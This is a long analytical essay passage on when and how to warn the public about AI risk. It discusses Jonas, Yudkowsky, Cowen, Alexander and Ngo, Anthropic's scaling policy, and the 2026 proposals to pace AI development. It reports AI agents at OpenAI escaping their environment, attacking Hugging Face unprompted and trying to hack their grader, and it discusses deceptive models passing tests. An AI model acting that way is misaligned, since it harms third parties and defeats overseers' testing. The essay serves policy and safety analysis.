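The rule rests on an axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Jonas offered no proof of it at that point in his book. Because the axiom is a prohibition, neither a large prize nor a small risk can justify breaking it. It also rules out a technology that would leave people alive but change what it is to be human.

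Jonas wanted people to feel fear as well as reason about it. People fear a violent death without any effort, but hardly anyone fears for those who will live in two hundred years. Jonas therefore thought people have a duty to imagine the distant effects of what they build, and a second duty to let themselves be moved by what they imagine. He believed this would also teach them what they value, since people know what they don't want much sooner than what they want. His main concern was slow ecological ruin from growing production, consumption and population, rather than sudden disaster.

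His rule works best when only one option could end in doom. Suppose AI might escape human control, but without AI, scientists might fail to stop a terrible pandemic. Then both options come with a prophecy of doom, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

It is also hard to reconcile with Clark's call for candor. Jonas raised the possibility that saving the planet would require a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Dinneen defends him by reading such passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing willingly before somebody forces them to. Even on this generous reading, Jonas chose his words for their effect, which makes him a poor model for someone whose whole message is an honest report of what he doesn't know.

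In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas also says that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it is unjust to mock them afterwards because things "did not turn out so bad after all". This is reasonable when people heeded the warning and changed course. If they ignored it and the disaster still never came, the prophets were wrong or lucky, and the public is entitled to consider that when judging their next warning.

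### Waiting for a sign that everyone accepts

In his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to explain why people who see signs of danger often do nothing. MIRI announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

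Yudkowsky started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students sat filling out a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of those who were alone, 75% did something about it, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight never reacted, even after the smoke had made them cough. He thinks this happens because nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to appear calm, and each person then takes the others' calm as a sign that there is no danger. In his view, a fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it.

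Yudkowsky predicted that no event would convince people it was time to act on AI. Someone will always be able to explain away the latest advance, and even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. So people will probably feel too uncertain to act until it is too late to do much.

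He proposed a way to examine that feeling. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by a certain year, but finds this too uncertain to act on, should imagine that everyone else also believed it was 50% and agreed on what to do about it. If acting then seems easy, the person was held back by fear of looking foolish rather than by uncertainty.

Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, replied in "Beyond fire alarms" that even real fire alarms do not work like this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people who are asleep, making a noise that is unpleasant to sit through, and giving nervous people something to point to besides a hunch.

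She finds that concern about most dangers grows without any decisive moment. Worry about the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering began with a few scientists and spread through evidence and argument, despite opposition. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it, so her advice is milder than Yudkowsky's. She says people who learn that no alarm is coming shouldn't rush to act for that reason alone, but should study the signs they have and correct for a probable bias towards calm.

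Events since then fit Grace's account rather better. Yudkowsky was right that no sign would settle the argument. In 2026, some experts feared a takeover within a year, while others compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be 20 years away. But this disagreement did not stop people from acting. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies backed a slowdown.

Grace's essay also suggests how a warning like Clark's can help. She thinks Stephen Hawking's statement that AI was a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, because Hawking was respected and took responsibility for the judgment. Clark's talk contained little new evidence about AI, but it made it easier for the next worried engineer to speak without seeming hysterical. It would have had the same effect if his fears were groundless, so a chain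 of such statements can't replace evidence.

### A right to know

Another argument for speaking up is that people are entitled to know when a company exposes them to a risk it doesn't understand, however likely or unlikely the danger is. Clark hinted at this when he said that the rest of the world "deserves" a vote on AI, though he did not develop the thought.

In medical research, not knowing the risks can itself be a reason to warn people. American rules for research on human subjects require scientists, where appropriate, to tell volunteers that a treatment may carry risks nobody can currently foresee, even if the scientists don't suspect any particular harm. They must disclose this because a volunteer who thinks the treatment is well understood hasn't really agreed to take part in an experiment.

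The comparison doesn't extend to individual consent, because a volunteer who hears about unforeseeable risks can go home, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with advanced AI. Telling the public is therefore useful only if people can act collectively on what they learn, such as by voting or pressing for safeguards. The right to know also supports only an accurate report of uncertainty. Campaigners who exaggerate the danger and companies that hide it both violate that right.

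### Cowen, Alexander and the "safe uncertainty fallacy"

Not everyone thinks that ignorance calls for a warning. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) drew nearly the opposite lesson in an essay first posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also warns that long arguments about the future tend to drift towards pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society might hold together, which makes the gloomy story more convincing. He thinks people should "take the plunge" while continuing to work on alignment, and he has funded some of that work himself.

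The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander soon answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander could not find a strong version of Cowen's case, so he considered three readings and rejected each.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things rarely kill humanity, so people need strong evidence before they expect AI to. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on which cases one counts. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But human ancestors have also given rise to a more intelligent species about a dozen times, and by his account the new species wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. One has to decide whether AI is more like an invention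 or a successor species before choosing a base rate, so the base rate can't settle that question.

Cowen may instead have meant that extinction must be improbable because it is only one of many possible futures. Alexander objects that an approaching alien starship would not become less dangerous as people thought up more harmless reasons for its visit. On the last reading, Cowen meant that a risk counts as zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors reassured people that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between humans, although nobody had yet studied whether it could.

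Alexander's own proposal is less convincing than his criticisms. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone with a different number needs to argue for it. But someone could be totally uncertain about three statements: AI will cause human extinction, AI will save humanity from extinction by some other cause, and AI will do neither. At most one can be true, so they can't each have a 50% chance. The result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which is much the same flaw he finds in counting scenarios. He doesn't rely on the rule in practice either, since he puts the chance that AI will cause extinction at 33% after a lot of thought about that particular question.

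Alexander also passes over what is probably Cowen's best argument. Cowen thinks that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people can't choose to stay where they are. They can face a turbulent future with the benefits of AI or without them, and if America holds back, China may build it instead. On this view, every option is uncertain, but building AI at least offers some benefits. The argument deserves a serious answer, but it depends on the kind of forecast that Cowen says nobody can make. He expects AI to help with other existential risks and perhaps to extend American leadership, which he couldn't foresee if the effects of AI were unforeseeable.

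### When ignorance is dangerous

It is just as bad to reverse Alexander's fallacy and argue that since nobody knows how this will go, it will be a disaster. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a new sweetener, battery or phone app either, so if that argument were sound, people would have to raise the alarm over every one, and the public would soon stop listening.

The maximin rule means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But a person with enough imagination can find a terrible worst case for almost anything, including caution. A ban on AI, for example, might leave the world without the one medicine it turns out to need. Adopting the rule is still an understandable mistake. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* discusses how tempting it is to people who can name several bad outcomes but can't say how likely any of them is.

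Not knowing what a technology will do justifies a warning only with further premises, usually that the technology is powerful, moves fast and is hard to reverse. When doctors first test a new drug, they don't know what it will do, but that is mainly a reason to run the trial, because they can give the drug to a few volunteers and stop if the volunteers fall ill. A gene drive, a genetic change that scientists engineer to spread on its own through a wild population, could alter a whole species, and people might have no way to reverse it. Not knowing what a gene drive will do is therefore a good reason to alert the public before anyone releases it.

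These premises are claims about the technology, so someone who relies on them isn't arguing from ignorance alone. For AI, they are unevenly supported. Tests show directly that AI's abilities are large and growing quickly, though Narayanan and Kapoor would say that its effects on society arrive much more slowly. Irreversibility has the weakest support of the three because, although nobody can undo an open release, a permanent loss of human control is still a prediction.

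The case also assumes that the technology is dangerous unless somebody gets a great deal right. This premise is less obvious than the others but may matter more than any of them. A passenger plane is dangerous in this way, whereas a new design of chair is safe unless somebody makes a bad mistake. If the engineers who built a plane said they didn't understand how it flew, that would be reason enough not to board. Cowen imagines a reader raising this objection, and answers only that the old stability is ending whatever people do.

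Several people make the same point about AI in the comments on Ngo (2023), *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a post about how to discuss unprecedented risks. One expects many of his own predictions about AI to be wrong, which makes him more pessimistic. He writes that it seems hard to align a system if people can't even predict when it will become aware of its own situation. Another argues more generally that doubting your model of the future is reassuring only if you have a separate reason to expect things to go well by default.

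Much of the disagreement between Cowen and the people who want to warn the public is about what happens if nobody gets AI right. Most tools that work badly are useless, and people fix them or throw them away. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal could do enormous damage. Someone who can't tell which of these AI will be can't conclude that disaster is likely, but should take the builders' lack of understanding seriously as a risk, even though the same ignorance about a new kind of chair wouldn't justify a warning.

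### Warning from conviction

MIRI's warning comes from people who believe they know the answer. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In late 2020 it reported that its main research effort since 2017 had largely failed.

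In early 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that public communication and policy change had become its top priority, ahead of research. Harlan Stewart, who joined its communications team at the time, explained in the institute's newsletter that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. Part of that hope came from the public's reaction. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. At a US Senate forum that December, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

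Clark says he cannot rule out a disaster, while MIRI says human extinction is very likely if developers rush ahead. This explains most of the difference between their demands. Not knowing what AI will do is a reason to demand information, but expecting it to kill everyone is a reason to demand that developers stop.

Yet the main reason MIRI gives for its pessimism is that people know far too little about how to align a system smarter than themselves, and it wants the halt to last until that knowledge has drastically improved. It is also completely confident that AI is like a passenger plane, in that people who build it without understanding it will almost certainly fail. A critic of MIRI should dispute that premise, and could do so while accepting everything MIRI says about how little researchers know.

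One advantage of MIRI's confidence is that events can show it to be wrong. If companies built systems well beyond human ability and nothing terrible followed, MIRI would have made a large and public mistake. Clark claims only that a bad outcome is possible, which is much safer for the speaker because a good outcome would not contradict it. That claim also gives a government less guidance about what to do.

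The change of strategy illustrates how warning the public and studying the technology compete for the same people. One reader of MIRI's announcement predicted that the institute would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. The announcement included a dissenting note from a staff member, who thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that arguments based on experiments would persuade officials and company leaders more than philosophical appeals to the public. But MIRI did not give up research altogether. Stewart reported that it was hiring a new team of five to eight people to work on the technical side of regulation, including the weaknesses of existing safety proposals. A call for a halt also requires research, for example into how to enforce it.

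### Saying how unsure one is

People who want to warn the public often express their uncertainty in a way that stops the conversation. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, noticed this in his debates with Yudkowsky and traces it to two different habits of stating a probability.

Under what Ngo calls "inside view norms", speakers report what their own picture of the world implies and make no allowance for gaps in it. Under "Knightian norms", which he names after Frank Knight, speakers first adjust for whatever their picture may have left out. Under these norms, someone who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because imagination is a bad guide to this subject. Unlike Knight, Ngo is willing to put a number on this kind of uncertainty, based on things like how long someone has studied the subject and how many of their predictions have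 come true.

Sometimes the question is faulty. Someone in 1923 who asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years would not have considered a future in which people live on as software, and might not know whether to count it. Someone in 1823 who tried to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023 could not have named computer science, because it didn't exist. Ngo therefore suggests allowing a third answer besides yes and no, which is that the question is the wrong one to ask. The same caution applies to asking whether AI is a tool or an agent.

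Arguments between people with these two habits go badly. In Ngo's invented example, one person says there is a 90% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and the other objects that nobody could be so sure about something so unprecedented. The first replies that they have thought about it a lot, the second insists that such forecasts are impossible, and both get frustrated. They spend the whole conversation on how confident anyone can reasonably be, without discussing any reasons for thinking that AI is dangerous.

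To avoid this, Ngo advises speakers to describe their reasoning where they can, and to say that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive instead of announcing that everyone will die. If they make a claim about the world, they should word it so that it would still hold if they allowed for more unknowns, and adding "probably" is often enough. If they give a number, they should explain that it comes from their own model and would change with their view of how much that model might miss. He admits that this makes a warning slightly less forceful, but a warning that nobody knows loses almost nothing by it.

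By this standard, Clark's statement that he can't rule out things going badly is a very good warning. Cowen could accept it without giving up any of his beliefs, and then ask why Clark is worried. Insisting that AI is a real creature, however, invites the kind of argument Ngo wants to avoid.

One commenter doubted that Cowen had misunderstood anybody. In this reader's view, Cowen thinks societies prosper by being optimistic about the unknown, Yudkowsky thinks AI is the wrong place to try that optimism, and they would still disagree however carefully they spoke. Another commenter went further than Ngo and suggested that people who issue a warning should name the assumptions it depends on and describe what they would expect to see if those assumptions were false. Such a list makes a warning from ignorance easier to trust, because the public can tell what discovery would lead the speaker to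 withdraw the warning.

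## Doing both: research that says when to sound the alarm

Researchers can also say in advance what discovery would lead them to warn the public. They could then study a technology without using their research as a reason to stay quiet. The best-known plan of this kind is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), in which the company explained why it was building a technology it was worried about.

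Anthropic had found it hard to predict how even the next AI systems would behave, so it took no strong position on how difficult it would be to make advanced AI safe. The task could be very easy, impossible or anything in between. Anthropic divided this range into three scenarios and asked what its research would be good for in each.

### What the research is for in each scenario

In the optimistic scenario, developers' existing methods are largely sufficient. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers the raters prefer. The main dangers are misuse, lost jobs and shifts in power between countries. Safety research would mostly help useful products arrive sooner, and Anthropic might put more effort into advising policymakers.

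In the intermediate scenario, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected its research to matter most here, because it could identify the dangers and spread safer ways of training AI.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, or choose its values, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence that safety methods cannot prevent a catastrophe and to "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from developing dangerous AI. If the problem were slightly less hopeless, the world might halt AI progress while researchers kept looking for a solution.

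One research program can serve all three scenarios because some of Anthropic's researchers develop methods for making AI safe, while others try to show where those methods fail. If the methods keep failing despite extensive work, Anthropic would see that as a key sign that the problem can't be solved. The tests that exposed the failures would also help convince everyone else. An alarm based on those tests would be much stronger than Clark's, which rested mostly on how little anyone understood.

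Failed research can be explained in more than one way, though. MIRI's main research effort had largely failed by 2020, and an outsider could conclude either that alignment is extremely hard or that MIRI had chosen the wrong approach. A long run of failed experiments can't show that no method will ever work. If the pessimists are right, research will probably produce, at most, good evidence that nobody will solve the problem soon, though that might be enough to justify a halt.

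### Two awkward admissions

Anthropic admitted that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until someone had built a very powerful system. An AI that wanted to deceive its developers would have good reason to behave well during testing, so people should expect excellent test results from both a safe system and a very dangerous one.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive. If a deceptive model would pass every test that a safe one would, passing them all leaves the chance at 20%. If researchers had a method that caught half of all deceptive models and never flagged a safe one, a pass would lower the chance to about 11%. Anthropic hoped to find such a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a model performs internally. It thought that telling deceptive models from safe ones was nearly impossible by other means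 but "merely very difficult" with this one. It is unclear whether researchers can do it in time.

Anthropic also admitted that signs of a pessimistic scenario could be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that it should always assume it may be in such a scenario unless it has sufficient evidence otherwise. Like Jonas's rule, this gives priority to the bad forecast, but evidence can overturn the assumption.

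The word "may" weakens the rule. By its own account, Anthropic would have to stop building very advanced AI if it acted as though the pessimistic scenario were true. Assuming only that the scenario may be true lets it keep training larger models as long as it keeps looking for signs of danger, as it has done.

The two admissions are also hard to combine. If the worst case looks like the best case, good behavior isn't sufficient evidence that all is well. Anthropic did not say what evidence would be sufficient, so a company could follow the rule for years without learning whether it should stop.

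### How a conditional commitment works

Anthropic's 2023 plan included a partial remedy. The company said it would soon promise publicly to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. This is a conditional commitment, a promise made in advance to warn, pause or add safeguards if a stated finding occurs. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's treatment of Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025, shows how the parts fit together:

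1. **A named capability.** Anthropic was looking for the ability to give substantial help to people with only basic scientific training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **A test.** In one of several, people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high.
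3. **A threshold.** Anthropic had to act once it could no longer rule out that a model had the ability.
4. **A promised response.** The company had to protect the model better against theft and add safeguards against people using it to make such weapons.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the line, but it applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out. This put the 2023 rule about assuming the worst into practice.

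So a threshold has had real consequences, but Anthropic has also changed the promises attached to it. Shortly before releasing Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protecting the model against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and dropped its original promise to pause training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

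Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives another reason for keeping such promises flexible. When a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, he says, requirements that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the work, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. This is a good argument for changing a test that measures the wrong thing. It is a much weaker argument for dropping a promise to pause, because the case for dropping it was about competitors rather than anything new Anthropic had learned about the danger.

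### From disclosure to binding rules

Amodei's essay, published in June 2026, also explains why Anthropic spent years asking governments for little more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might help people make biological weapons or do great harm on its own, but he didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. A transparency law was safer to pass early because it would produce the evidence that later laws needed. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53 in California and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

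By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence now existed. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, had shown that leading models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. He now wanted AI rules modeled on those for aircraft. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. A legislative framework released with the essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk.

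This applies the combined strategy to law, with disclosure first and binding rules once the findings justify them. A drawback, which Amodei acknowledges, is that legislators can take several years to act. He worried that their first steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints its central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. According to Notebookcheck, they thought companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress would no longer depend on how fast people can work. They wanted a way to slow down that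 outsiders could verify. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they went to the government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

### The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

Amodei asked for an actual slowdown in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an accident at OpenAI, a group of AI agents had broken out of their intended environment and, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire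 internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models after the accident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious extent, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

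He became more specific on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarizes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a leading model or begin using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training as well as its release.
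- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period would keep a much stronger model from immediately helping to build the next one.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic took some of these steps without waiting for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company will keep each new leading model out of research on improving future models for 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for everyone. It is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work and has paused general releases of new leading models until its filters against misuse improve. It has also put off training its next model from November until January at the earliest. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay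 because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

These measures have drawbacks, and a waiting period may delay progress less than it appears to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has seen, but the reason for them is easy to follow and suggests that waiting periods alone won't provide Amodei's extra year or two.

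### Limits tied to a yardstick

OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

A limit has to be set on some measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. To calculate it, developers give the model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and record the probability *p* that it assigned to the token that came next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

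*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that this one number measures what drives progress in AI. Most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict an enormous body of text, and later techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors gauge the company's progress.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which describes the plan as common limits that each lab would promise not to cross until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This is a conditional commitment with an unusually strict default, which suits a world in which the worst case may look like the best. Anthropic's policy for Opus 4 required developers to respond when a test suggested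 danger. Under this plan, they would have to stop at the limit even if every test looked fine, and could continue only after improving their oversight.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but he thinks using loss as a limit has drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would need to address. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company that had reached the limit might therefore keep making its models more capable by putting more work into that stage.

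Some evidence suggests that models can improve a lot while their perplexity stays the same. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) compares models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as at the leading edge (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and companies facing a cap would try harder to get around it. Even so, a limit that halved the pace would slow progress far more than a two-week wait. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure about perplexity but thought it a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because companies keep learning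 to get more out of the same computers.

In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the OpenAI proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He would be right if each company could decide that its own safeguards were good enough, but a limit that rises only after proof of safety could hold for a long time if an outside body made that decision.

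### Whether this is the promised alarm

These proposals suit the intermediate scenario, in which enough work will solve the problem if people have time to do it. The July letter asks for the means to slow down later, while Amodei, Altman and Brockman ask for precautions. None of them is sounding the alarm that Anthropic promised for the pessimistic scenario, in which it would warn that safety methods cannot prevent a catastrophe and that nobody should build the most advanced systems. Amodei believes nearly the opposite. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

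Whether a weaker alarm is appropriate depends on whether they are right about the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would let development resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing to China.

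The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei's September essay offered to slow down to 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop. After hearing about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

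Other critics see no reason for any alarm. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl calls talk of self-improving AI a "hype train". Anthropic's evidence is that AI writes more of the code, but another skeptic, Giansiracusa, says this shows only that the technology is helpful. The accident at OpenAI is harder to dismiss this way, because agents attacked a target that nobody had given them.

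### Speeding up what one wants to study

Anthropic's strategy requires it to build some of the most powerful AI in the world, which may bring the danger closer. In 2023 the company justified this by saying that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also expected that if future models were very dangerous, only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of it. This last reason is a problem for combining research with sounding the alarm, because the most convincing alarm may require someone to build the kind of system the alarm is about.

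At first Anthropic limited the harm by staying behind. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. That defense no longer applies, because Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

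He replies that a leading company can pull the others towards safer habits. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the gain in safety outweighs the loss of time. His own case for slowing down also weakens the original argument. If current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", as he wrote in September, researchers have plenty to study without a stronger model.

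### Who decides when to warn

A company that earns money from AI has an obvious reason to postpone any warning that would stop its sales. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market when Amodei called for a slowdown. He thinks the industry shouldn't set its own pace, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. A mild warning may not cost a company money, though. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the company announced the November measures.

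Amodei agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution, though mainly because a single reckless company could endanger everyone. Testers with the power to block a model would address both concerns, as long as the companies don't choose them or control what they publish. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic are a step toward this, but METR's experience with redacted evidence suggests that access alone isn't enough.

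The promise to sound the alarm also has no stated trigger, so a company can always put it off. Amodei writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he gives no test that would change his mind. No test result caused the six-week delay either. He says Anthropic simply wanted to meet a higher standard and was not responding to an incident or a credible suspicion of one.

The best defense of this vagueness is that a trigger chosen too early may measure the wrong thing, as Amodei found with safety requirements. But a company could publish a trigger, revise it openly and let outsiders judge each revision. The public would still learn more from that than from a promise to stop if the company ever changes its mind. Governments can also act on their own findings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided its capabilities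 resembled those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models.

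## When to warn now and when to wait for results

Anyone who publishes a trigger for sounding the alarm has to decide how likely a danger must be to justify a warning. Weather forecasters face this choice whenever a storm might miss the coast, and they can make it with a simple method called the cost-loss model.

### The warning threshold

Suppose a town can pay *C* to protect itself from a flood that would otherwise cost it *L*. If the probability of a flood is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so the town should protect itself when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C/L*. Palmer and Richardson give the example in *Decisions, decisions…!* of a precaution that costs a tenth as much as the damage it would prevent. People should then act on any forecast above 10%, even though the precaution will often turn out to have been unnecessary.

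A public warning about a technology rarely prevents the whole loss, because some people ignore it and some of the measures it leads to don't work. If it averts only a share *e* of the loss, it saves *peL* on average, and people should give it when

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Suppose a warning about advanced AI would cause 2 units of loss through wasted effort and missed benefits, a disaster would cause 100, and the warning would avert half of the disaster's harm. The warning threshold is then 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much loss a warning about AI would cause or how much harm it would avert.

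Under the formula, two people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to warn. If one of them thinks a warning would avert only a tenth of the loss, their threshold is 20% instead of 4%. The size of the loss matters just as much. Someone who thinks human extinction is a hundred times worse than the disaster above should warn at a probability of 0.04%, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely.

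Different kinds of alarm also have different thresholds. Suppose the danger would cause a loss of 100. A plain statement that nobody knows what AI is might cost 0.1 and avert 5% of that loss, which makes it worthwhile once the probability of the danger reaches 2%. A campaign for a halt might cost 20 and avert 80%, which makes it better than silence above 25%. But a warning that costs 2 and averts 50% is better than a halt until the probability reaches 60%, because the halt costs another 18 and averts only another 30% of the loss. A campaigner who compares a halt only with silence will therefore ask for one much too early.

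### When people stop listening

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss model to Aesop's fable. Sending six villagers up the hill for an hour at $10 each costs the village $60, and losing three sheep at $200 each to a wolf costs it $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is above 10%. He could do his job well even if as many as nine in ten of his warnings were false, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

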